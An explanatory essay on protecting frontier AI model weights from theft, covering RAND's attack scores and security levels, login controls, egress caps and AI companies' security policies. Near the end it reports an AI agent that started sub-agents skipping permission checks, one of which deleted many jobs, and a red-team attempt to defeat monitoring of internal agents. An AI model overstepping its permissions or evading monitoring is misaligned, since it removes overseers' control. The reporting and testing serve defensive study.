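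The estimated score for bribery and extortion jumps from 1 to 4 between OC2 and OC3. A recruiter doesn't have to reveal whom he works for. If an engineer thinks her company is too secretive, he can pose as a campaigner for openness, and if she thinks AI is advancing too fast, he can pretend to be trying to slow it down. This makes recruitment easier and less risky for the recruiter, since an engineer who reports him can only report the false story.

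Getting a candidate hired takes longer, and only states score above 1 for it. States can train people years before choosing a target, because many employers look for similar qualifications. An investor can use its leverage over the organisation to promote a partnership that requires access.

The low scores for stealing a secret partly depend on how the researchers sorted the cases, so a score of 2 doesn't mean that states rarely get past an identity provider. This vector covers keys that many systems trust, such as the key a certificate authority uses to vouch for websites. By that description, it should include the signing key that a Chinese group stole from Microsoft, but RAND lists that incident as a supply-chain attack, a vector that scores 5 for OC4. RAND lists the forged logins of the SolarWinds campaign under a third vector, weaknesses in authentication, which scores 3.

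The scores also don't give the chance of a theft, because an attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. The imagined victim is an average technology company with only widely available protections, so a well-defended company should do better than the scores suggest. But many state operations never become public, and the experts may not know the newest methods, so the researchers think it prudent to assume that they have underestimated the threat.

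### How many of the vectors a passkey affects

This table sorts Nevo and colleagues' attack vectors by whether strong login would stop them. They don't sort the vectors this way themselves, so the classification is an interpretation of their descriptions, and others might classify some vectors differently.

| Category | Vectors | Effect of strong login |
|---|---|---|
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Partly blocks three; sometimes hinders the fourth, expanding access already gained |
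| Running unauthorized code | 4 | None |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | None, because the attacker defeats the system that checks logins |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Helps only if the company also closes weaker ways to log in |
| Attacks specific to AI systems | 5 | Almost none |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Makes an overheard password useless |
| Physical access | 7 | Leaves no password for a planted recorder to capture |
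| Supply chain | 3 | Helps only where a vendor's staff use it too |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Doesn't limit what an insider may do with his own access |

The three vectors in the first row are social engineering, password cracking and exposed credentials. Phishing-resistant authentication stops one form of social engineering, the fake login page. It does not stop an attacker from persuading the help desk by phone to reset an account, or persuading an employee by email to install a program.

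Password cracking fails against an employee who has no password, but programs and old servers may still have them. In the 2014 attack on Sony, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) guessed the passwords for connections between computers.

Exposed credentials are ones left where an attacker can find them. People can't write down a passkey, but machine credentials often turn up in published code. The researchers cite a count in which 5.5 of every 1,000 changes to code on GitHub contained a password, key or similar secret.

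These three vectors would score lower at a company with passkeys. The average company in the estimates uses a password plus a text message or an app as the second factor, and the researchers note that slightly more advanced social engineering gets past either second factor. They don't give a separate score for a company that uses security keys.

The share of attacks that strong login affects shrinks quickly as attackers become more capable. An amateur has a score of at least 3, meaning a 40% or better chance of success, on only three of the 38 vectors. Strong login affects two of those three, social engineering and exposed credentials. An OC2 attacker reaches that score on five vectors, including the same two. An OC3 attacker reaches it on 19, an OC4 attacker on 29 and an OC5 attacker on 36, but strong login affects only three of them in each case. Good passkeys therefore remove much of what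 is likely to work for an amateur but hardly limit a state's options.

### Why strong login counts as a baseline

Nevo and colleagues also define five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop most OC3 operations. They worked with the experts to list the minimum protections each level seems to need. They present the lists as a guide for security teams, not a formal standard.

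SL1 requires multi-factor login but accepts text messages and apps. SL2 is the first level to require FIDO login, the kind that passkeys and security keys use, for sensitive interactions with the weights. Each level includes everything from the levels below, so a company that wants SL4 or SL5 also needs FIDO login. But SL2 as a whole is meant to stop only attackers like a lone professional with $10,000. It doesn't cover insiders, whom the researchers call one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

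Strong login is a baseline because every higher level requires it, but none above SL2 relies on it alone. It is also relatively uncontroversial, since the experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2.

The researchers name eight urgent priorities for AI companies, none of which concerns login. They include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access and setting up a programme against insider threats. The researchers chose measures that companies hadn't yet fully adopted, and they may have left out login because many companies already had strong login in 2024.

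The higher security levels require protection that survives the failure of any one part. SL3 requires two independent security layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Some invented numbers show why the requirement grows with the attacker's skill. An attacker who gets through any given layer half the time would get through two layers 25% of the time, four layers 6% and eight layers 0.4%. A state with a large stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about might get through each layer 90% of the time. It would then get through four layers 66% of the time and eight layers 43%.

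The calculation works only if the layers are independent. Two layers that trust the same identity provider count as one against an attacker who controls that provider.

### Closing one route out of five

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker's attempts to phish an engineer succeed 50% of the time, and passkeys cut this to 1%. If the attacker has no other way in, his overall chance of getting in also falls from 50% to 1%.

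Now give a better-equipped attacker four more routes, such as a poisoned software package, a bribed employee, a vendor and an unknown software flaw. Each works 20% of the time, independently of the others. If *p* is the chance that phishing works, the chance that at least one route works is

$$P = 1-(1-p)(1-0.2)^4$$

This gives about 80% with passwords and 59% with passkeys. A perfect login that nobody could ever phish would still leave it at 59%.

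The company could instead keep its passwords and cut the attacker's chance of success on each of the other four routes from 20% to 5%. That would also lower the attacker's overall chance to about 59%. Doing both would lower it to 19%. Passkeys are probably the cheaper of the two changes, so they are a sensible place to start, but most of their value against this attacker appears only once the other routes are harder too.

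Real routes aren't independent, because an attacker who is good at one is often good at others, and a company that watches its network closely makes several harder at once. RAND's scores also don't belong in this formula, because they measure progress towards the weights rather than complete thefts.

### Multi-party authorization

Controls that apply no matter who is logged in can reduce several of these risks at once. For example, with multi-party authorization, which Nevo and colleagues introduce at SL3, neither Mara nor a thief who controls her laptop can export a model without Tom's approval.

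The strongest version builds the rule into the encryption. Suppose the weights are unreadable without a key *K*. The company gives Mara a random string of bits, *A*, and gives Tom the string *B* for which

$$K = A \oplus B$$

The circled plus combines the strings bit by bit, giving 1 wherever they differ. Either string alone reveals nothing about the key. A forged login statement can't supply the missing string, though it could supply a missing approval if a server merely counted approvals. But once Mara and Tom have combined their strings, the whole key exists on some machine, and an intruder on that machine can copy it.

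Mara and Tom can also agree to steal the model together. To make this harder, NIST suggests rotating approvers. Another danger is that Tom gets used to approving Mara's requests without reading them.

Systems with multi-party authorization often allow people to bypass it in emergencies, and the RAND researchers warn that attackers look for these bypasses. Experts also told them that certain people in operations or legal departments may have access to everything, including all the encryption keys. Some of these people know little about technology, which makes them good targets.

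### Narrow interfaces and isolation

The restricted interface that would keep a thief using Mara's session from downloading the model is first required at SL3. Nevo and colleagues add that the program handling the weights should offer only simple forms of access and contain as little outside code as possible.

Security then depends on the interface, which may have flaws of its own. SL4 therefore calls for specialised hardware at every external interface and for confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the processor. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though it wasn't ready for production use in 2024.

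Model distillation, another attack vector in the study, uses many of a model's answers to train an imitation. The attacker may be a customer with a genuine account, so strong authentication doesn't help. Limiting how many requests each account can make at least slows the attacker down.

Isolation means cutting the network connections between the weights and the outside world. At SL5, all copies except those that serve customers stay on a completely isolated network. An intruder can't log in to that network from outside, even with valid credentials.

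Isolated networks still exchange data with the world, for example on USB sticks. RAND scores digital access to such networks at 2 for OC4 but 4 for OC5. RAND cites the security firm ESET, which found 17 malware toolkits that reached isolated networks over 15 years, all apparently made by states. Isolation can also fail by accident. One expert said that unintended communications happened about 300 times a year on classified networks that were supposed to be isolated.

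### Limiting how fast weights can leave

An egress limit takes advantage of the large size of the weights. If a model takes up *S* bytes and the connection carries *r* bits per second, copying it takes

$$t=\frac{8S}{r}$$

seconds. For a model of two terabytes, that is 4.4 hours at one gigabit per second and 185 days at one megabit per second.

A thief might stay hidden for half a year, although the median intruder in Mandiant's espionage cases went undiscovered for 122 days. He could also finish sooner by compressing the weights. If he reduced them to a quarter of their size, he would need 46 days, or less than 12 if he could also use four connections with separate caps. The company therefore has to apply one cap to all connections combined and base it on the size of a compressed copy.

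At SL4, Nevo and colleagues require hardware to enforce the cap, because an intruder with administrator rights could change a limit set in software. Neither a passkey nor an administrator's account would help the intruder change a limit enforced by hardware.

The experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and that companies could introduce them with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt that work. The study doesn't settle the question, but rough arithmetic suggests that both sides could be right about different systems.

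If a token of text takes about four bytes, one megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens per second. That is enough for roughly 600 people to receive answers at the same time, at 50 tokens per second each. A research group could work with this bandwidth unless its members needed to export large amounts of the model's internal data.

A public service answering a million people at once would need about 1.6 gigabits per second. A thief who used all of that capacity could take two terabytes in under three hours. If the company gave each server its own low bandwidth cap, an intruder on one server would again need months. But an intruder who controlled every server could take a different piece of the model from each, and the only obstacle would be that customers would stop getting answers.

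### A draft standard for the highest level

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* turns RAND's sketch of SL5 into more specific requirements. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published this first draft in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that consults AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

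Its main idea is to put the weights in small isolated areas, called weight enclaves, inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world. Only tested and digitally signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Researchers, including AI models that run experiments, work in the larger network and send requests to the enclave.

Hardware caps how much data can leave each enclave. Thiergart and colleagues intend the cap to prevent weight theft even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the attempt. They assume the model is much larger than the results researchers need to take out. To stay under the cap, a company could process results inside the enclave or remove the model's long intermediate reasoning before sending an answer. The draft does not set the limit, because it depends on the size of the model and on how long a theft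 the company wants to rule out.

The cap also applies to the company's own work. Each enclave must be in one building, and anything too large for the cap must travel on encrypted disks. That could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres, because they have to exchange large amounts of data during training. One speculative solution in the draft is to carry updates between sites once a day.

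Operations on the weights require two people, at least one of whom must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Two such people must also be present whenever anyone is in the rooms that house the network. The draft relies on these rules partly out of doubt that a private company can vet people well enough against a top state operation. It leaves open whether companies will need government help with vetting.

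The draft also calls for AI processors that protect the weights even from the computer the processors are installed in, which is difficult to achieve. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, this protection still depends on the computer's main processor, and makers of commercial chips don't promise that their products will resist physical attacks. Companies have to ask for such features years before a chip goes on sale.

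The proposed network serves the company's own researchers. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most valuable models to provide more value by automating research inside the company than by answering customers. Serving internal users makes isolation much more practical, but it leaves out the case the RAND researchers found hardest, a model that has to be available over the internet.

### Secrets that are too small for a cap

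Attackers can also steal the knowledge of how to build a company's models, including training techniques and model designs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) applies RAND's method to this knowledge. It draws on consultations with 20 experts, held partly at a workshop in May 2025, and lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as the earlier study.

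Six of the vectors are new, and most of these involve watching or listening to people. An attacker might look over a researcher's shoulder on a train, draw her into conversation at a conference or approach someone who has left the company. A valuable idea may fit into a few sentences, so it lacks what the researchers call a "size defense". A cap of one megabit per second would delay the theft of a two-terabyte model by half a year but let a page of notes through in a fraction of a second.

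The main protection for research knowledge is compartmentalization, which means dividing it up so that few people know the whole. This hinders daily work more than protecting weights does, because researchers make progress by talking to each other. Strong login helps keep outsiders out of documents and chat systems, but many attempts to steal research ideas don't involve a computer. The recorder OpenAI found in its conference room could have picked up such ideas without anyone logging in.

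Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model immediately, while someone who steals a training method still needs computers, data and skilled engineers to use it. A state that has all three might prefer the method because it can be used for many future models.

The newer study also rates some simple attacks as more feasible. Its experts thought even amateurs could attack through the software supply chain, whereas the 2024 study gave amateurs the lowest score for a similar attack. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the later experts were considering a different target and gave yes-or-no answers that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues converted into scores. Still, the TanStack attack of May 2026 suggests that the higher rating is closer to the truth for software packages.

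### Where the experts disagree

The experts in the 2024 study mostly agreed about what amateurs, professionals and crime syndicates can do, but agreed much less about states. They also agreed more about ordinary hacking than about spying, break-ins and supply-chain attacks. The estimates are therefore least certain for the attackers and methods that matter most once a company has phishing-resistant authentication.

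Experts particularly disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company drastically cuts that number, for example to a few dozen or fewer. Others thought this unnecessary, unrealistic or not worthwhile. Nevo and colleagues suggest that narrow interfaces can ease the conflict by letting more people use a model while fewer are able to copy it.

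Experts disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought the protections listed for SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. "Securing AI Model Weights" said in 2024 that SL5 wasn't yet possible, that the necessary measures might take about five years, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. It cautiously defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

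The SL5 Task Force is more optimistic, at least about models that stay inside the company, but its draft doesn't prove the pessimists wrong. The draft still lacks a reliable way to detect malicious content in training data, and the task force isn't sure that a company can protect long-distance links between its sites from a state attacker.

Testing won't easily settle the argument either. A red team, a group that a company hires to attack its own systems, can test whether the company would resist a lone professional or a small group, but the company can't hire 1,000 specialists with secret methods and give them several years and $1 billion.

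## What AI companies say their security covers

Outsiders can't test how well a company would withstand an attack by a state, so they depend heavily on what the company discloses. The most useful details are which attackers it claims to stop and which controls it relies on, and Anthropic has been unusually specific about both.

### Anthropic's list of attackers

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, defines a security standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The standard applies, for example, to a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon.

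Under ASL-3, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected" against theft of the weights by hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and its own employees, though with a large exception for employees. The standard also covers states that use known methods against many targets at once. It excludes about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, and states that single out Anthropic, whether through new attack methods or by compromising an insider.

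ASL-3 is not equivalent to RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, while ASL-3 doesn't cover the insiders best placed to take the weights.

Anthropic's explanation for not covering state attackers has changed. In 2025, its reason was that the protection wasn't necessary yet, because it expected testing to confirm that models at this level wouldn't add much to the harm such attackers could already do. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it acknowledged not having the protection, which it wrote requires "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved." Both explanations can be true, but only the second helps a customer or government judge whether Anthropic could stop a state attack.

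Anthropic repeated the exclusions in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document, the company added that no leading AI developer can currently stop such attackers. This is more convincing about Anthropic than about its competitors, because Anthropic can't know their defences in detail and a company has little reason to understate its own security.

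### Excluding the people with access

Before May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic described this on its policy updates page as a minor revision to a footnote.

Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider by access, not skill. A sophisticated insider has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. A basic insider has no persistent or temporary access. Mara starts jobs on a cluster that loads the weights, so she would be a sophisticated insider even if she knew nothing about hacking. An engineer who could request access but hasn't done so fits both definitions as written, though Anthropic presumably means to count her as sophisticated.

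Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. The weapons risk it had in mind involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets around a model's safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. It also thought the few employees who could steal a model didn't significantly affect the risk. For models that can automate AI research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the models themselves, which doesn't require theft.

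A weakness in the first reason is that a single thief can give many people access by posting the weights online, as someone did with LLaMA and Miqu. Jailbreaks may still be the more likely route, but a company can't recall a stolen model the way it can fix a jailbreak.

Critics also questioned the timing, because Anthropic published a report on activating its ASL-3 protections later the same month. They suspected that it had added the exception because it couldn't meet the old standard, but no public evidence confirms or rules this out.

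Their more important objection was that many outside attackers can take over an insider's device or account, so a company that is vulnerable to many of its insiders is also vulnerable to those attackers. On paper, Anthropic promises to stop a criminal gang that controls Mara's laptop but does not promise to stop Mara herself, although both would pass the same checks.

The promise still has some substance, because the gang first has to get onto the laptop, where Anthropic has defences that Mara doesn't need to overcome. Once the gang is working through her laptop, most of the controls that can still stop it are ones that would also stop her, and Anthropic doesn't claim that those are good enough.

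### Where login fits among the controls

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic lists ten notable controls that protect its model weights. The fourth is hardware security keys. Anthropic says they reduce credential theft through fake login pages, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

The table shows which of Anthropic's ten controls would hinder three thieves who have already got past the login page. Anthropic doesn't sort the controls this way, so the table is an interpretation of the company's short descriptions.

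| Control | Thief with Mara's token on his own computer | Thief working through her laptop | Mara herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A second employee approves access to weights | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Only approved software runs on staff devices | No | Yes | Partly |
| Hardware security keys | No | No | No |
| Only approved devices can log in | Partly | No | No |
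| Weights can't go to outside cloud storage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Privileged cloud users log in again every hour | Partly | Partly | No |
| Separate networks for sensitive systems | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Central logs and anomaly detection | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Sensitive requests must come from approved networks | Yes | No | No |

Mara passes all four controls, which check her key, device, session and location. But several of them work well against a copied token. Anthropic says it wants the rule on approved networks to stop attackers using stolen tokens on their own systems, as the CircleCI intruder did.

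The second employee's approval counts as only partial protection because Anthropic describes it as applying to requests for access. Once a colleague has approved Mara's request, she can misuse the access, and someone who controls her laptop may be able to as well. Requiring a separate approval for each export would be stricter.

Anthropic treated security keys as a basic measure before it adopted ASL-3. Its lower standard, ASL-2, which is meant to stop most opportunistic attackers, already called for "advanced authentication like security keys" in highly sensitive interactions. This agrees with RAND, which first requires FIDO login at SL2.

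In October 2024, Anthropic planned to grant temporary access to its model weights only after a prompt on a hardware device, a stated justification and another employee's approval. It also planned to use fake model weights as bait for intruders and to sweep regularly for listening devices. Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding, so they don't establish how access works today.

The public version of the February report has one redaction in its list of controls, in the item on the second employee's approval. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists the same ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Readers therefore can't tell whether every account that can reach the weights needs a hardware key. Anthropic has a reasonable motive for the secrecy, because thieves could use a list of exceptions to decide where to start.

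### What version 3 changed

In version 2.2, Anthropic promised that if a model could dramatically speed up AI development, it would meet at least a standard called ASL-4, which would protect the weights from states. Anthropic hadn't yet defined what ASL-4 required. It had also reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without similar safeguards.

Version 2.2 was stricter for a model that needed ASL-3 security. If Anthropic couldn't meet the standard or find an adequate interim measure, it would delete the weights.

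On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this approach with version 3.0 of its policy, which stopped specifying lists of controls for future models and separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 from July, keeps that separation.

Anthropic now includes protection against states in its recommendations for the industry. For models that can automate the work of top research teams, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. It also recommends preventing even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, from gaining any significant ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to these recommendations on its own.

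Anthropic's own plans for such models are less specific about results. The company plans to run research projects on unusually strong security and to keep complete logs of important AI development work. It would use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble, including suspicious behaviour by insiders. These measures could help a great deal, but a company could carry out all of them and still be unable to stop a state from stealing its model weights.

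Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument seems weaker for theft than for other risks, because a thief who steals a developer's weights gets its work whatever its competitors do. But strong security also slows research, so a company that adopted it alone could still fall behind.

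Version 3.4 contains commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed those measures. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to know whether either condition holds.

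The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the rewritten policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic had always described the policy as open to revision, so perhaps those people should have relied on it less. The objection still matters to anyone deciding how much to rely on the next version.

Version 3 changed less for current models. The February Risk Report still used ASL-3 to describe existing protections, with the same exclusions for sophisticated insiders and for states that target Anthropic.

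### Plans for stronger security

Anthropic now sets its security goals in a public roadmap, and says these are not hard commitments. As of 19 October 2026, it aimed to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It had also just added goals for the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own. It has redacted parts of the roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers.

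Anthropic's roadmap has changed on isolated networks, which RAND requires at SL5. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that they were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much extreme security would slow its researchers, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put little work into the matching physical protections, such as guards and locked rooms. The prototypes are real progress, but without those protections they are still a long way from SL5.

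Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the roadmap, also shows projects the company considered but didn't select. In February 2026, its candidates for ambitious projects included continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles and a trial in which even internal researchers would use models only through an interface, without direct access to the raw weights. Both address the insiders that ASL-3 excludes. Anthropic instead chose the secure research environment and a method of checking which weights had produced a model's output. It may still be working on the other ideas, but it didn't make them public goals.

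Anthropic says it will maintain the rigour of its existing protections but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers."

### Whether a cloud partner's staff are insiders

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka argued that Anthropic was breaking its own policy. He began with its promise to resist corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude from their data centres, so the weights must be on machines there. If a senior executive at one of these companies approved a theft, its staff could get physical access to the machines and alter the access records. He thought a competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights from a server's memory without much difficulty.

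None of this involves logging in as an Anthropic employee. Confidential computing is meant to fix this weakness by protecting the weights from whoever runs the server.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern.

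Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said that the scenario was outside the policy's scope. He doubted that these companies had executive-approved teams for stealing from partners. His main concern was individual terrorists and small groups, and he thought that security against most opportunistic attackers was enough for models at that level.

The two then disagreed about the word "insider". Habryka and the people he had consulted took it to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. Karnofsky thought it could include people at partner companies who had authorised access. On Habryka's reading of the footnote, including partners' staff would make 2,000 to 3,000 people insiders, rather than the 50 to 100 he had expected.

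Karnofsky said he didn't think thousands of people at partners had authorised access to the weights. But the footnote refers to access to *systems that process* weights, which is much broader, and he wasn't sure why Anthropic had worded it that way. Habryka pointed out that the narrower reading brought back his original complaint, because if only people with authorised access count as sophisticated insiders, then a data-centre executive without it is an ordinary corporate spy, whom Anthropic has promised to stop. Karnofsky guessed that such a person would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, but he wasn't confident.

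Habryka seems to have the better argument about the wording. But he put the chance that one of the three companies would attempt the attack within a year at about 6%, and he didn't think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless. The companies would risk an enormous scandal, and they already earn money from hosting Claude. A spy inside one of them would have neither reason to hold back, although a spy working for a state would fall under a different exclusion.

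Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer definition in the next version. The security appendix of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report repeated the phrase about systems that process model weights and didn't mention partners' staff.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two leading developers said less in their 2025 frameworks about which attackers they aim to stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* described a "High" security standard in general terms and left a "Critical" standard for later. It didn't specify which attackers the High standard should stop and which were out of scope, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether OpenAI meets that standard.

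Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used RAND's security levels, from about SL2 up to about SL4 for models that could largely take over AI research. Even the lowest level would therefore include strong login, and each RAND level also indicates which attackers the security is meant to stop. But DeepMind presented the levels as recommendations for the industry and said its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

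DeepMind named a more ambitious target than Anthropic's current standard, but Anthropic explained more about its controls and their limits. The documents can't establish that DeepMind was better protected, so comparing only the targets could mislead readers.

### What outsiders can check

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to define which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outside attackers without state backing. This makes it harder for a company to leave those attackers undefined, as OpenAI did.

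A published control can also fail without the company noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons requests blocked nothing in traffic from its human-feedback vendors, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. This traffic included roughly 133 million exchanges from about 50,000 people. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped them from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic found no concerning misuse when it reviewed the surviving records, but it had to revise its earlier risk rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* remarks that safety reports rarely correct earlier ones.

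Those filters don't protect weights, but another incident in the August report is more relevant. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start others that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's automated monitoring didn't cover these agents, and the company learned of them only because of the deletions. It would not have had that clue if a thief had copied files without deleting anything. Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee and every use of sensitive clusters.

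Outsiders know about both failures because Anthropic disclosed them. A company that has disclosed no such failures may still have had some.

Anthropic gives some people more information than it gives the public. Under version 3.4 of its policy, at least 200 employees must receive the complete Risk Report, so they can object if the public version is misleading. An outside reviewer must read a nearly unredacted report if it covers a highly capable model and the redactions in the public version would prevent readers from judging the risk. The reviewer then publishes an opinion on Anthropic's reasoning and its redactions. The rules do not require Anthropic to let the reviewer try to steal the weights.

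Version 2.2 required independent experts to test Anthropic's systems regularly by attacking them, but Anthropic had to share the findings only with its own management. Publishing the full findings before the flaws were fixed would be unwise, but a company could still publish when the test took place, which kinds of attacker the testers imitated, whether they reached the weights and how long they took.

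A staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to defeat the monitoring of Anthropic's internal AI agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by August.
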